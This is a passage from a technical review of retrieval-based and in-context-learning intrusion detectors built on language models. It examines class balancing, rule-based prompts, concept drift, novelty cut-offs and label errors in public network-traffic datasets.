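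Meaningful class names seem to help when there are many classes. In the 13-class test of Wu and colleagues, names such as "gambling" worked better than arbitrary symbols at every number of examples tested. With only two classes, symbols worked as well as names once there were 32 or more examples.

Calibration is an established remedy for label bias. It estimates the model's bias towards each label, often from a blank query, and corrects for it. It helps only partly in extreme cases, and it left a 40-point gap in Liu's tests.

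In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models copy the closest example or apply a rule from the prompt. Their prompts assigned endings to made-up words, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. An example showed that "big one zud" is "zud-or-um", and the model had to work out "big many wug". The rules give "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

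Of the 17 models, six strongly favoured the copied answer, eight strongly favoured the correct one, and three fell in between. Size didn't explain the split, since the older Pythia-12B copied the answer while Qwen3-1.7B, with a seventh as many parameters, followed the rules.

With raw flow records, copying the label of the most similar example is nearly what a detector should do. Copying becomes a fault if the prompt contains rules, because the most similar rule may name a class whose conditions the flow doesn't meet. A builder who wants to use rules should therefore check whether the model applies a rule's conditions or just copies its label. *Contrast Matters* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned only on prompts with similar examples copied more blindly than models fine-tuned on a mix of similar and dissimilar ones.

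### Forcing the labels to balance

If models lean towards frequent labels, an obvious fix is to show the same number of examples from each class. Wang and colleagues tried this by taking the 32 nearest records and building a set of eight, repeatedly adding the closest record from whichever class had the fewest so far.

Accuracy fell on all 19 datasets with both models. Average accuracy dropped 7.5 points for Gemma 3 12B, from 84.2% to 76.7%, and 10.6 points for Qwen3 8B, from 82.6% to 72.0%.

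Suppose 28 of the 32 nearest records are benign and four are attacks, and the nearest eight include seven benign records and one attack. The balanced set has four of each. Judging by its neighbours, the flow is probably benign, but the balanced prompt makes the two answers look equally likely. Balancing also replaces close records with more distant ones, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the new label counts.

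Some of the largest losses, between 17 and 21 points, came on an online-shopping dataset and two software-defect datasets, where one class is much more common than the other. Network traffic is usually even more imbalanced. But a balanced prompt may help a model catch more rare attacks while also raising more false alarms, and accuracy on imbalanced data mostly reflects the false alarms. Wang and colleagues don't report recall for the rare class.

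Results on text are mixed. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *CLL-RetICL*, compared the nearest examples with an equal number of the nearest examples from each class. These are accuracies averaged over three language models:

| Task | Nearest examples | Equal number per class |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Topic of news articles | 92.9% | 90.6% |
| Emotion in short messages | 67.2% | 67.5% |
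| Whether a sentence is grammatical | 72.4% | 80.8% |

The grammar task stands out, probably because two sentences on the same subject can easily differ in whether they are grammatical. Similarity is therefore a poor guide to the label, so an uneven mix of labels among the neighbours is mostly noise, which balancing removes. Similar news articles usually share a topic, so their label counts are useful and balancing discards some of that information.

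*Rethinking Label Consistency of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a method that instead selects similar examples with consistent labels. The method beat plain similarity search in the paper's own tests.

By this reasoning, balancing the retrieved examples by label would probably hurt a traffic detector's accuracy if the search uses a good distance measure, but it would discard little information from the label counts if the search is as weak as the one in RAG-IDS.

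### Turning mistakes into rules

MA-IDS and its successor SERA-IDS avoid showing raw flows at all. They show rules that a language model wrote after misclassifying labelled traffic.

MA-IDS, by Islam and colleagues, gives a model a misclassified flow, the wrong answer and the correct one, and the model writes a rule in plain language. Their example rule is to classify a flow as a denial-of-service attack if the average gap between outgoing packets is large, no packets come back, and the flags show only a request to open a connection.

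The program stores the rule under the embedding of the misclassified flow. For a new flow, it fetches the single most similar entry, or nothing if the similarity falls below a cut-off.

MA-IDS writes more rules for the classes that the model gets wrong more often. On NF-ToN-IoT, it wrote 2,010 rules for injection attacks and 69 for backdoors. The rule retrieved for a backdoor flow is therefore more likely to be about another attack, and it is the only retrieved evidence in the prompt. Islam and colleagues read the low count as a sign that backdoors are easy to recognise, which would limit the harm. The rules also undergo little quality control. Four of those for NF-BoT-IoT are for a class called "Noise", which isn't one of the dataset's four classes.

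SERA-IDS, by Islam and Dina, changes the format of the rules, adds a check before a rule enters the collection, and retrieves more of them.

Every rule sets conditions on the same features, using the misclassified flow's values as thresholds. If a value is below the feature's median, the condition is "at most this value". Otherwise, it is "at least this value".

This method is simple but crude. Suppose SERA-IDS builds a rule from a password-guessing flow that sent 1,980 bytes, and most flows send more. The rule's condition becomes "at most 1,980 bytes". A nearly identical attempt that sends 1,990 bytes doesn't meet this condition, but an unrelated flow that sends 60 bytes does.

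**Admission.** A new rule gets four scores between 0 and 1. They imitate an address-reputation service, a malicious-or-benign verdict, a feed of current threat activity, and a comparison of the rule's description with known attack techniques. The program computes:

confidence = average score × share of scores that are at least 0.5

Rules with a confidence of at least 0.80 enter the collection, and the rest wait for an administrator. Scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.40 average 0.81, and three of the four reach 0.5, so the confidence is 0.81 × 0.75 = 0.61 and the rule waits. One score below 0.5 caps the confidence at about 0.66, so a rule can skip the administrator only if all four scores reach 0.5.

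This held back 56 candidate rules on NF-BoT-IoT, under 1% of the total, and 3,043 on NF-ToN-IoT, or 22%. The scores come from a synthetic test environment instead of live services, and they don't measure whether a rule classifies flows correctly. Wang and colleagues, who added rules to some of their prompts, checked this by keeping a rule only if it matched at least three labelled records and was right on at least 70% of its matches.

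The program retrieves the 20 nearest rules, keeps the best one for each class, and puts at most five in the prompt. If the 20 rules cover only two classes, the prompt contains two rules, along with the results of checking the flow against their conditions.

### How much of the gain comes from the rules?

Islam and Dina ran the same models without rules, with the MA-IDS design and with SERA-IDS. These are the results for Llama 3.1 on NF-BoT-IoT, which has five classes in this test:

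| | Accuracy | Macro precision | Macro recall | Macro F1, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.208 | 0.135 | 0.142 | 0.117 |
| MA-IDS design | 0.730 | 0.806 | 0.676 | 0.696 |
| SERA-IDS | 0.847 | 0.795 | 0.948 | 0.865 |

The scores in the last column weren't all calculated the same way. For all six SERA-IDS results in the paper, the reported macro F1 equals the harmonic mean of macro precision and macro recall. The scores for the other two designs don't fit that formula and are probably averages of the classes' F1 scores. The first method never gives a lower score than the second, so the comparison favours SERA-IDS. By the first method, MA-IDS would score 0.735, and the gain would shrink from 0.17 to 0.13.

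The macro recall of 0.948 is also puzzling, given an accuracy of 0.847. The two measures are equal when every class is equally common in the test. Islam and Dina describe equal quotas, except that very rare classes such as data theft contribute whatever flows they have. With four equal classes and a smaller fifth one, that accuracy allows a macro recall of at most about 0.88. One possible explanation for the higher figure is that replies without a valid label count against accuracy but not recall.

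Accuracy is the safer comparison, and it rose by about 12 points for Llama 3.1 on this dataset. Across the three models and two datasets, the gain over the MA-IDS design ranged from 6 to 75 points. The largest gain was for Phi-4 on NF-ToN-IoT, where the MA-IDS design classified only 12% of flows correctly.

SERA-IDS is probably a real improvement, but the cause is unclear because the format and the number of rules changed together, as Islam and Dina acknowledge. Testing one structured rule and five prose rules would separate the two effects. The admission check, the one-rule-per-class limit and the comparison with the flow also lack separate tests.

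Neither paper compares rules with the raw flows they came from. Retrieving the misclassified flows with their correct labels might produce some of the same gain over zero-shot classification.

### One rule per class and balanced records

SERA-IDS shows the model one rule from each of several classes and does well. When Wang and colleagues showed models an even mix of records, accuracy fell in every case. The experiments changed different things, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

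Wang and colleagues started from the eight nearest records, which already made a strong prompt, and balancing removed useful ones. The MA-IDS design started from a single rule, so retrieving one for each of several classes added evidence. Islam and Dina didn't run the equivalent test, comparing their selection with the five nearest rules regardless of class, which might have done better.

A raw record mainly contributes its label, and much of the evidence is in the mix of labels among nearby records. Balancing the retrieved examples by class removes that evidence. A rule instead contributes conditions that the program can check against the flow. If the flow meets twelve conditions of one rule and three of another, the model has a reason to prefer the first, even though each class appears once. A second rule for the same class could still help, but repetition matters less for rules than for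 raw records.

Islam and Dina drew equal numbers of flows from nearly every class, so a prompt that makes all the classes look equally likely matches their test data, which gives it an advantage. The same prompt is at a disadvantage on the datasets of Wang and colleagues, which kept their natural class proportions.

That difference matters for anyone copying the SERA-IDS design. With one rule per class, at most one of the five rules can be about benign traffic, so the model may see a harmless flow alongside four descriptions of attacks. Even in the balanced test, macro precision for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 was 1 to 7 points lower than with the MA-IDS design. Islam and Dina suggest the extra candidate classes may be the cause, and they consider the lower precision acceptable because a missed attack usually does more harm than a false alarm. But if nearly all the traffic is benign, flagging a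 slightly larger share of harmless flows could produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

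## What happens when current traffic is unlike anything in the corpus?

A nearest-neighbour search always returns something, even if every stored record is far from the new flow.

Suppose an intruder starts smuggling stolen files out of a network inside DNS requests, the lookups that turn website names into addresses. The corpus contains benign traffic, password guessing, port scans and floods, but nothing like this. With *k* = 3, the search might return:

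| Neighbour | Label | Distance | Weight (1/distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | benign | 2.1 | 0.48 |
| 2 | port scan | 2.4 | 0.42 |
| 3 | benign | 2.6 | 0.38 |

A distance-weighted vote gives "benign", with 67% of the weight. In this invented network, ordinary flows usually have a neighbour within 0.3, but even the closest of these records is seven times that far away. The vote doesn't reflect this because each neighbour's share of the weight depends only on its distance relative to the others. If every distance were ten times smaller, "benign" would still hold 67% of the weight.

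A language model that sees the retrieved neighbours' labels but not their distances gets the same misleading information as a vote among those neighbours. Wang and colleagues found that models did even worse than the vote when all the neighbours were distant.

### Letting the detector abstain

The simplest remedy is a distance cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.6, none of the three records qualifies, so the program can label the flow "novel" and send it to an analyst. This doesn't identify the attack, but it avoids a confident "benign" label.

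The cut-off for calling a flow novel has to come from real flows. A builder can take labelled flows that aren't in the corpus, measure how far each one is from its nearest record, and set the cut-off at, say, the 99th percentile of those distances. One ordinary flow in a hundred will then exceed it, so on a network with a million flows a day, 10,000 will be labelled novel even if the traffic hasn't changed.

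A similarity cut-off can have no effect if it is set too low or too high. The RAG-IDS system built by Apurba and colleagues penalises retrieved records whose similarity to the query is below 0.40, but its text embeddings typically give neighbours a similarity of about 0.97, and switching the penalty on left the scores unchanged. The separate filter had a cut-off of 0.9943, which no record could reach, so the program fell back on the ordinary search results every time and gave no sign that it had done so.

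Because of that fallback, the filter also could never make the system abstain. Apurba and colleagues describe the system's "unknown" answers as deferring to human analysts when the evidence was too thin, but the system answered "unknown" only when the model's reply contained no valid class name, regardless of how close the neighbours were.

Luo and colleagues designed MalRAG's prompt so that the model can abstain by answering "novel". If the pruning step removes every neighbour found by one of the three searches, the prompt includes a message that there are no similar samples and that the model should focus on the other information.

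A cut-off on retrieval distance only helps with attacks that look unusual. If an attacker smuggles files in flows of ordinary size and timing, the nearest records will be benign and close, and the detector will label the flows benign on evidence that looks good.

### New attacks, altered attacks and altered normal traffic

Traffic can move away from the corpus in different ways, and a cut-off affects each one differently:

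| What changed | Example | Likely verdict without a cut-off | Effect of a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new type of attack appears | Files smuggled out in DNS requests | "Benign", or the wrong attack | Flags it, if it is far from every record |
| A known attack changes | A password-guessing program waits a minute between attempts | Correct if the old records are still nearest, otherwise "benign" | May replace a correct label with "novel" |
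| Normal traffic changes | A company installs a new backup program | An attack with similar volume, such as a flood | Replaces a false accusation with a "novel" flow that someone still has to check |

Altered versions of known attacks make the retrieval cut-off hard to choose. With a loose cut-off, the system still retrieves the old records and can name a disguised attack correctly, but it also uses distant records to label attacks that are new.

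Altered normal traffic probably causes the most work, because there is so much of it. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (Zha, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes even subtle changes in benign traffic as a common cause of sharp rises in false alarms. Changes in traffic, whether normal or malicious, are called concept drift. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) calls drift in attack detection permanent and partly adversarial, since attackers deliberately change their methods.

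There is also a kind of drift that no cut-off can notice. Zha and colleagues split the probability of seeing a flow *x* with a label *y* into two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

The flows themselves can look different (a change in P(x)), or the same flow can now deserve a different label (a change in P(y | x)). As an example of the second, suppose a company's technicians use a remote-control program for years and then stop. If an intruder later uses the same program, the nearest neighbours in the corpus will be hundreds of near-copies labelled "benign", which was correct when they were recorded but is now out of date.

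### MalRAG's test on later malware

To test MalRAG on novel traffic, Luo and colleagues built its corpus only from CTU-13, the collection with seven malware families. They then mixed CTU-13 flows with malicious traffic collected later. One mix used the attacks in DAPT-2020, another used malware on Android phones, and the third used control traffic that they had collected themselves from four families, including Trickbot. The correct answer for all the later traffic was "novel".

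MalRAG's normalized accuracy, which combines performance on known and novel traffic, was between 0.72 and 0.85, higher than that of all five competing methods in every mix. Two of those methods, CADE and ICE-CP, are distance methods that train a neural network and call a flow novel if it lies too far from the centre of every known class.

A normalized accuracy of 0.72 is hard to interpret on its own, because the measure is commonly a weighted average of accuracy on known flows and accuracy on novel ones. With equal weights, a system that labeled every flow "novel" would score 0.50. A system that scored 0.72 could have classified 94% of known flows and only half of novel ones correctly, or the reverse.

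The language model may contribute little to recognising unfamiliar traffic. Luo and colleagues found smaller differences between models here than in the test on known malware, which they attribute to the pruning step that removes most of the irrelevant records before they reach the model. If pruning removes every neighbour, a program can label the traffic "novel" without a language model.

The test is probably easier than real use. The later collections come from other networks and recording set-ups, so their flows may look unfamiliar for reasons unrelated to the attack. On a live network, a new attack arrives over the same links and through the same servers as other traffic. The test also covers only one row of the table above, because the known malware came from the same collection as the corpus and so hadn't changed, and no mix included a new kind of harmless traffic.

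### Judging new attacks without neighbours

If the nearest records mislead a model about new attacks, a fixed set of examples might be safer. Severo, Quincozes and Dias (2026) tested a prompt with fixed examples in *Jev-IDS*, but didn't compare it with retrieval. Their detector uses Jev, a model released by TypeSafe AI in September 2026 that answers predefined questions with probabilities instead of generating text.

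The traffic came from NSL-KDD, an old benchmark that divides flows into normal traffic and four broad categories of attack. Severo and colleagues drew examples at random from each category, and every test flow got the same ones. The test had 2,000 flows, of which 874 were normal and 1,126 were attacks. They counted 300 of the attacks as novel because the specific attack type never occurs in the training data. The last column below is worked out from the reported precision and recall:

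| | Labelled data | Known attacks found | Novel attacks found | Normal flows wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | None | 67% | 62% | 2% |
| Jev | One example per category | 79% | 75% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | None | 84% | 69% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | One example per category | 87% | 71% | 7% |
| Random forest | One example per category | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Random forest | Full training set | 76% | 26% | 2% |
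| Isolation forest | Normal traffic only | 64% | 57% | 2% |

The abstract gives a higher figure for Jev's recall on novel attacks, 0.838, but that comes from an earlier pilot with only 300 flows.

A random forest trained on the full training set missed three quarters of the novel attacks. It still ranked attacks above normal flows about as well as the language models did, so a lower alert threshold would have caught more of them. When trained on five examples, the random forest had perfect recall only because it flagged nearly everything.

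The examples helped Jev find more novel attacks but also doubled its false alarms, so part of the gain comes from Jev raising alerts more readily. More examples didn't help further, and recall on novel attacks slipped to 72% with eight per category.

The attacks are "novel" only in a narrow sense, since a new kind of flood still resembles other floods, and the prompt describes floods and may include an example of one. New attacks probably look least like old ones in the remote-to-local category, in which an outsider tries to gain access to a machine. With one example per category, Jev found 15% of the novel attacks in that category and Gemini found 7%. Severo and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence about new attacks on working networks. NSL-KDD is also so widely used that it may have been in the models' training data.

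A model given no retrieved records still found most of the attacks that the benchmark counts as new. When every retrieved record lies beyond the distance cut-off, it may be more useful to give the model a few fixed examples and ask for a general judgement than to show it the distant records. This would be easy to test.

### Five months of firewall alarms

Testing a detector on traffic from after its corpus ends is the most direct way to see how it ages. Bui, Boffa and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison of Large Language Models Performance for Intrusion Detection*, did this with 2.06 million alarms from commercially deployed firewalls, dating from 26 May to 10 October 2023. The task was to use each alarm's packet contents, addresses, ports and protocol to classify it as a successful attack, malware, a failed attempt, a false alarm or other traffic.

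The score is the average recall across the five classes, so guessing would give 0.20. Prompting alone did badly. On 100 alarms, 20 from each class, GPT-4 scored 0.45, while GPT-3.5 and three open models scored between 0.27 and 0.33. GPT-4 labelled half of the alarms as successful attacks. These models are now several generations old.

The retrieval method used a general-purpose text model to turn each alarm into an embedding, then gave the alarm the class of the nearest stored record. The next table compares this method with classifiers trained on the same records. The conventional classifier is the best of more than 50 combinations of methods and settings. BERT is a small language model that Bui and colleagues fine-tuned for the task.

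| | Random split | Records up to 15 August | Records up to 21 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of the nearest record | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Best conventional classifier | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

The 82% on known attacks and 62% on new attacks measure label copying, because no language model read the retrieved records in that test. Bui and colleagues scored only the search because checking free-text answers for hundreds of thousands of alarms was impractical. The survey *Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (Somani and Cherukuri, 2025) instead cites the figures as the accuracy of a language model with retrieval.

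All three methods' scores fell by 0.15 to 0.20 when their records ended on 15 August. Bui and colleagues attribute the drop to attacks that had never appeared before, but their description of the data suggests that much of it may have come from unfamiliar harmless traffic. Most of the alarms in the "false alarm" class occurred between 15 and 19 August, so records ending on the 15th missed nearly all of that burst. A method that went from recognising one of the five classes perfectly to missing it entirely would lose 0.20. This explanation is only a guess, because the paper doesn't break the scores down by class.

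Six more days of records can't fully explain why the problem seems to disappear. The test for the later cut-off is easier because it starts after 21 August and leaves out the burst itself. The corpus also barely grew, from 52,807 to 53,359 records, because Bui and colleagues sampled the alarms to balance the classes.

The last column also gives some evidence of how quickly a detector becomes outdated. Nobody updated the records during the 50 days after 21 August, yet copying the nearest label still worked as well as it did on the random split. In this data, performance dropped because of one sudden change in August, with little sign of gradual decay around it. An operator who updated the records on the first of every month would have had outdated records for two weeks, whereas one who updated them when the traffic changed might have lost only a few days.

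The alarms all come from firewall rules, so attacks that the rules missed are absent from both the corpus and the test.

### Adding new records

The next search can use a newly labelled record, but how much it helps depends on how the detector uses it. Suppose an analyst adds the first example of a new attack, and a near-copy arrives an hour later. The search returns the new record at a distance of 0.05 and four benign ones at 0.5. If the detector weights each vote by inverse distance, the attack record has a weight of 20 against a total of 8 for the benign ones, so that one record is enough to flag the traffic. In a plain majority vote, it loses four to one. A language model given the five labels without distances behaves somewhere between the two.

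The test by Sudasinghe and colleagues on internet-connected devices shows what to expect from a larger update. Their detector reached 42.6% accuracy on ten "unseen" attack types, but that result applies only after an operator has collected and labelled 7,000 records of those types. The test did not measure accuracy in the first hours of a new attack.

The benefit varied widely by attack type. For two kinds of web-server flood, at least one of the three retrieved records had the correct label 97% and 99% of the time. For the other eight types, including SQL injection and malware backdoors, the average was 54%, compared with 27% for three records chosen at random. Many of those attacks take place in the content of a request, but the records hold only statistics such as packet sizes, flags and rates, so adding more records of the same kind may not help tell the attacks apart.

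A working corpus would also be harder to search than this one, which contained only the ten new attack types. Normally their records would compete with records of benign traffic and every older attack. In a separate test on 24 familiar classes, without retrieval, the model recognised only 48 of 100 benign flows.

Adding records to the index can require other updates. If the distance measure scales each feature by its spread in the corpus, new records shift the scale, and the operator has to recompute the stored vectors from time to time. MalRAG's per-class thresholds also need recalculating. When a class has only two records and α is 1, its threshold equals the distance between them. If both came from the same minute of the same attack, that distance is tiny, and the system will reject the attack as soon as it varies a little. Examples from different days and machines are therefore more useful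 than a large batch from one incident.

### Retiring old records

Old records cost storage and search time, and some of them are wrong by now, like the benign label on the abandoned remote-control program. The crude solution is to delete everything older than some limit. A gentler one is to store the date of each record and let its weight fade:

weight = (1 / distance) × 2^(−age / half-life)

With a half-life of 90 days, here is how that would work for a new flow from the remote-control program:

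| Record | Distance | Age | Weight without dates | Weight with dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.2 | 360 days | 5.0 | 0.31 |
| Attack | 0.4 | 10 days | 2.5 | 2.31 |

The recent attack record now outweighs the older benign one, although it is twice as far away. But the same rule would heavily discount a rare attack the network last saw two years ago. Even if that attack's record nearly matched the current traffic, at a distance of 0.05, its weight would fall from 20 to about 0.08, less than the weight of any fresh benign record.

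A single half-life therefore can't suit every class. Benign records are plentiful and easy to replace, so they can expire quickly. Attack records are scarce, and old attacks come back, so a sensible policy would keep them much longer and remove them only when an analyst finds the label no longer holds. Neither of the systems discussed most here could apply such a rule as built, because Luo and colleagues index MalRAG's flows by identifier, protocol and feature vectors, not by time, and Apurba and colleagues delete the timestamp before building the corpus.

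The risk of forgetting is clearest in trained neural networks. Zha and colleagues simulated drift by dividing public datasets into "historical" and "recent" parts with different traffic, then updated a small neural network using only the recent part. In one test where the recent part contained new attack types, ordinary fine-tuning produced a network that found 98% of the recent attacks but only 10% of the historical ones. Their own method, DriftXpert, which keeps the updated network close to the old one, found 99% of the recent attacks and 75% of the historical ones. On another dataset, ordinary fine-tuning reduced recall on historical attacks to 0.01%.

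Adding records to a corpus doesn't overwrite the old ones, so retrieval avoids this kind of forgetting unless the operator deletes too much. But this requires keeping the old traffic, which Zha and colleagues assume many organisations can't do because of storage costs and the sensitive user information in the records.

### Noticing that the traffic has changed

An operator can watch for drift without labelling anything. DriftXpert groups the network's internal representations of historical flows into clusters and sets a limit on the distance from each cluster's centre, using the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, the same form as MalRAG's threshold. It then compares how many flows exceed the limit in recent and in historical traffic:

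outlier ratio = share of recent flows beyond the limit / share of historical flows beyond the limit

A ratio of 1 means no change. In one cluster, 37 of 7,095 historical flows were beyond the limit, compared with 4,988 of 8,184 after Zha and colleagues introduced new attacks, a ratio of 117 between the two shares. In a milder test, which kept the same kinds of traffic but shifted their statistics, the ratio for the largest cluster was 4.6. These changes were large and artificial, so the tests don't show how early the method would detect a gradual one.

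A retrieval system already measures the distance from each flow to its neighbours, so it could track the same ratio with almost no extra computation. If the share of flows beyond the cut-off rises from its usual 1% to 5%, something has changed, and grouping those flows by server and port would often show what. For example, a thousand unfamiliar flows from one machine at two in the morning may come from a new backup program, and an analyst could label a handful of them and add them to the corpus the same day.

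The ratio stays at 1 when the flows look the same but their correct labels have changed. To detect this change, someone has to recheck a sample of the flows that the detector labelled with confidence, including those whose neighbours all had the same label.

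## How do skewed or wrong labels in the corpus distort verdicts?

How many records of each class a corpus holds affects the verdicts, even if every label is correct. RAG-IDS, a system by Apurba and colleagues, stores equal numbers for its ten classes, so only a tenth of its corpus is benign, compared with 97.47% of the traffic the records come from.

### Correct labels in the wrong proportions

Suppose half the flows in a corpus are benign and half are attacks, and the new flow looks suspicious because a random attack flow is 20 times as likely as a random benign one to resemble it. Its neighbours will then include about 20 attacks for every benign flow, so only about 5% of them will be benign.

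If 97.47% of the network's flows are benign, though, the chance that a flow like this one is benign is:

0.9747 × 1 / (0.9747 × 1 + 0.0253 × 20) = 0.66

Two out of three such flows are harmless, although 95% of the neighbours are attacks. A vote can correct for this by multiplying each neighbour's vote by its class's share of real traffic, divided by that class's share of the corpus. With 21 neighbours, it works like this:

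| | Benign | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 1 | 20 |
| Weight per neighbour | 0.9747 / 0.5 = 1.95 | 0.0253 / 0.5 = 0.051 |
| Total weight | 1.95 | 1.01 |
| Share of the weight | 66% | 34% |

Reweighting is unreliable with few neighbours. If *k* is five, all five neighbours are attacks 78% of the time, and there is no benign vote to scale up. If one of the five is benign, the reweighted vote jumps from 0% to 91% benign. An operator who reweights therefore needs roughly a hundred neighbours. A vote over that many takes almost no extra compute, but a prompt with a hundred records per flow is slow.

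Prompting alone doesn't make this correction. The prompt contains a few records and their labels, but not the class shares of the corpus or the network unless the builder adds them. Even then, the model would have to do the arithmetic above, so it seems safer for the program to do it and put the result in the prompt.

A flow with a 34% chance of being an attack may still deserve an alert, depending on the operator's threshold. Without reweighting, a simple majority vote over the half-and-half corpus accidentally sets that threshold at about a 2.5% real chance of attack, which makes sense only if a missed attack is about 39 times as harmful as a false alarm.

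In the RAG-IDS corpus, the correction would make one benign neighbour count as much as 111 neighbours from the "exploits" class, or about 14,000 from the worm class. The reweighted vote would almost never label traffic as a worm, so the operator would need a much lower alert threshold for rare, serious attacks.

To detect the skew, an operator can label a random sample of the network's own flows and check how often flows whose neighbours are mostly labelled as attacks are attacks themselves. The same sample gives an estimate of the real class shares. If 25 of 1,000 sampled flows are attacks, the true share is probably between about 1.6% and 3.5%.

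The operator can't take the share of attack flows from a published dataset, because it depends on the software that turns packets into flow records. *A Novel Approach to Network Traffic Analysis* (2025) rebuilt part of UNSW-NB15 with a new tool, HERA, and labeled the flows using the original list of attacks. About 6.5% of the resulting flows were attacks, compared with 21.6% in the original release.

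Sampling records in their natural proportions avoids the need for reweighting, but it produces a corpus that is almost all benign and has very few examples of rare attacks. A random sample of 2,000 records from the RAG-IDS dataset would include about 51 attacks and have only a 13% chance of containing any worms. If the corpus has no worm records, retrieval cannot return one, whatever similarity measure it uses.

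A corpus builder can avoid both problems by keeping extra attack records and storing with each record the number of real flows it represents. With 200 records per class, each benign record would represent about 17,000 flows and each worm record about one. This requires no new labels, but the builder has to record the sampling rates when creating the corpus.

### Scattered errors and mislabelled campaigns

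Now suppose that the proportions are right but 10% of the labels are wrong. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that there are two classes and that the search always returns records whose true class matches the new flow. If the errors are independent, a single neighbour gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time. A majority vote of five is wrong only if at least three have wrong labels:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

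That is about 0.9%, so voting removes over nine tenths of the errors.

Now suppose the same 10% of records all belong to one attack campaign that an analyst mistook for a backup job. All five neighbours of any new flow from that campaign are then labelled benign. If such flows make up 10% of the new traffic, the detector is wrong on 10% of flows, whether *k* is one or fifty.

The neighbours also all agree, so these verdicts look like the detector's most reliable. A language model is unlikely to catch the mistake, since Wang and colleagues found that models almost always repeat a unanimous label.

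Label errors in traffic data often come in bulk because builders of public datasets typically run an attack program on a known machine at a known time and label everything that machine sends in that window as an attack. Huang and Yang (2026), in *SoK*, call this coarse inheritance, because each flow inherits the label recorded for the whole session. A browser update or a name lookup during the session gets the same label.

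One experiment measured the harm from wrong labels on MIRAGE, a collection of phone-app traffic in which system logs record the app behind each connection. It replaced each flow's label with the most common app among the other flows in the same recording. This changed only 4.54% of the labels but removed 23 of the 47 apps from the training labels. Training a small neural network on the altered labels instead of the originals raised its overall accuracy from 22% to 34% but lowered its average recall across the apps from 23% to 17%. A retrieval corpus with the same errors would have no records labelled with those 23 apps.

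### What researchers found in the public datasets

CICIDS2017, a week of simulated office traffic and attacks, is the best-studied case. Zong and colleagues used part of it for their retrieval experiment. Roszeitis and colleagues found it in 11 of the 21 few-shot detection studies they reviewed, more than any other dataset.

In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen re-examined the recorded packets and found that the labels depended only on addresses and time windows.

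The first error comes from CICFlowMeter, a program that groups packets into flows. It closed a flow as soon as one side signalled that it had finished sending, without waiting for the other side to finish. The leftover packets became separate records with the same label as the original flow. These fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset and contained no information about what the connection did. In some cases they also caused the program to swap the source and destination of the next flow, so the labelling rule could mark an attack as benign.

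Second, many flows labelled as attacks contained no attack. The controlling server refused two thirds of the supposed botnet connections. Most flows labelled as password guessing or cross-site scripting against websites carried no data from the attacker. A corpus that included these records would contain many empty connections labelled as attacks, and an ordinary failed connection could easily match them.

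Engelen and colleagues repaired the flow records and moved the empty connections into a separate "attempted" category. They then trained and tested a random forest on each version, counting "attempted" flows as benign:

| | Flows, original | Flows, corrected | F1, original | F1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
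| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| SQL injection on websites | 21 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Average weighted by class size | | | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The botnet result is the most convincing because it is based on hundreds of flows. After correction, the cross-site scripting test had only about seven flows, and the SQL injection test had three. The corrections also changed the test labels, so part of the improvement comes from scoring the classifier against more accurate labels.

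The weighted average didn't change. Pekar and Jozsa (2024), in *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity*, found the same on a larger scale. Their random forest scored consistently high on the original CICIDS2017 and on four repaired versions. They see this partly as a sign that the method is robust, but warn that high scores can hide flaws in the data.

A benchmark can't reveal a labelling error that appears in both the retrieval corpus and the answer key. Suppose a dataset's builder labels 1,000 flows from one port scan as benign, and a random split puts 800 in the corpus and 200 in the test set. For each test flow, the detector retrieves near-copies labelled benign and answers "benign", and the evaluation counts all 200 answers as correct. On a live network, these would be 200 missed scan flows.

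Lanvin and colleagues, in *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances*, also report duplicated packets and mislabelled attacks. The next version of the dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, has similar problems.

In *Pillars of Sand*, Engelen, Flood and colleagues (2022) examined 67 attack classes across five popular datasets and found mislabelled flows in 20 classes. In six of those, more than half the flows had the wrong label.

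Correcting the data doesn't always raise scores. In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) reran CADE, the distance-based method that MalRAG outperformed on novel traffic, on both the original and the corrected 2018 dataset. They left out the timestamps, which give away the attacks in this data. With the corrected data, CADE's F1 rose from 0.05 to 0.996 on infiltration attacks but fell from 0.12 to zero on password guessing. The choice of labelling rules can matter as much as labelling mistakes. In *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*, Larroche (2026) applied consistent rules to three well-known detectors of intruders moving between machines, and the results differed significantly from the published ones.

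RAG-IDS uses a version of UNSW-NB15, which has a related fault. Flood and colleagues found that the three most common combinations of packet counts among the dataset's "exploits" flows also account for 40% of its "shellcode" and "reconnaissance" flows, and that many of these flows appear to be essentially the same. Exploits and shellcode are among the five classes on which RAG-IDS scored zero. The labels may therefore explain some of the errors blamed on its text search, although XGBoost, trained on far more records, separated the classes much better.

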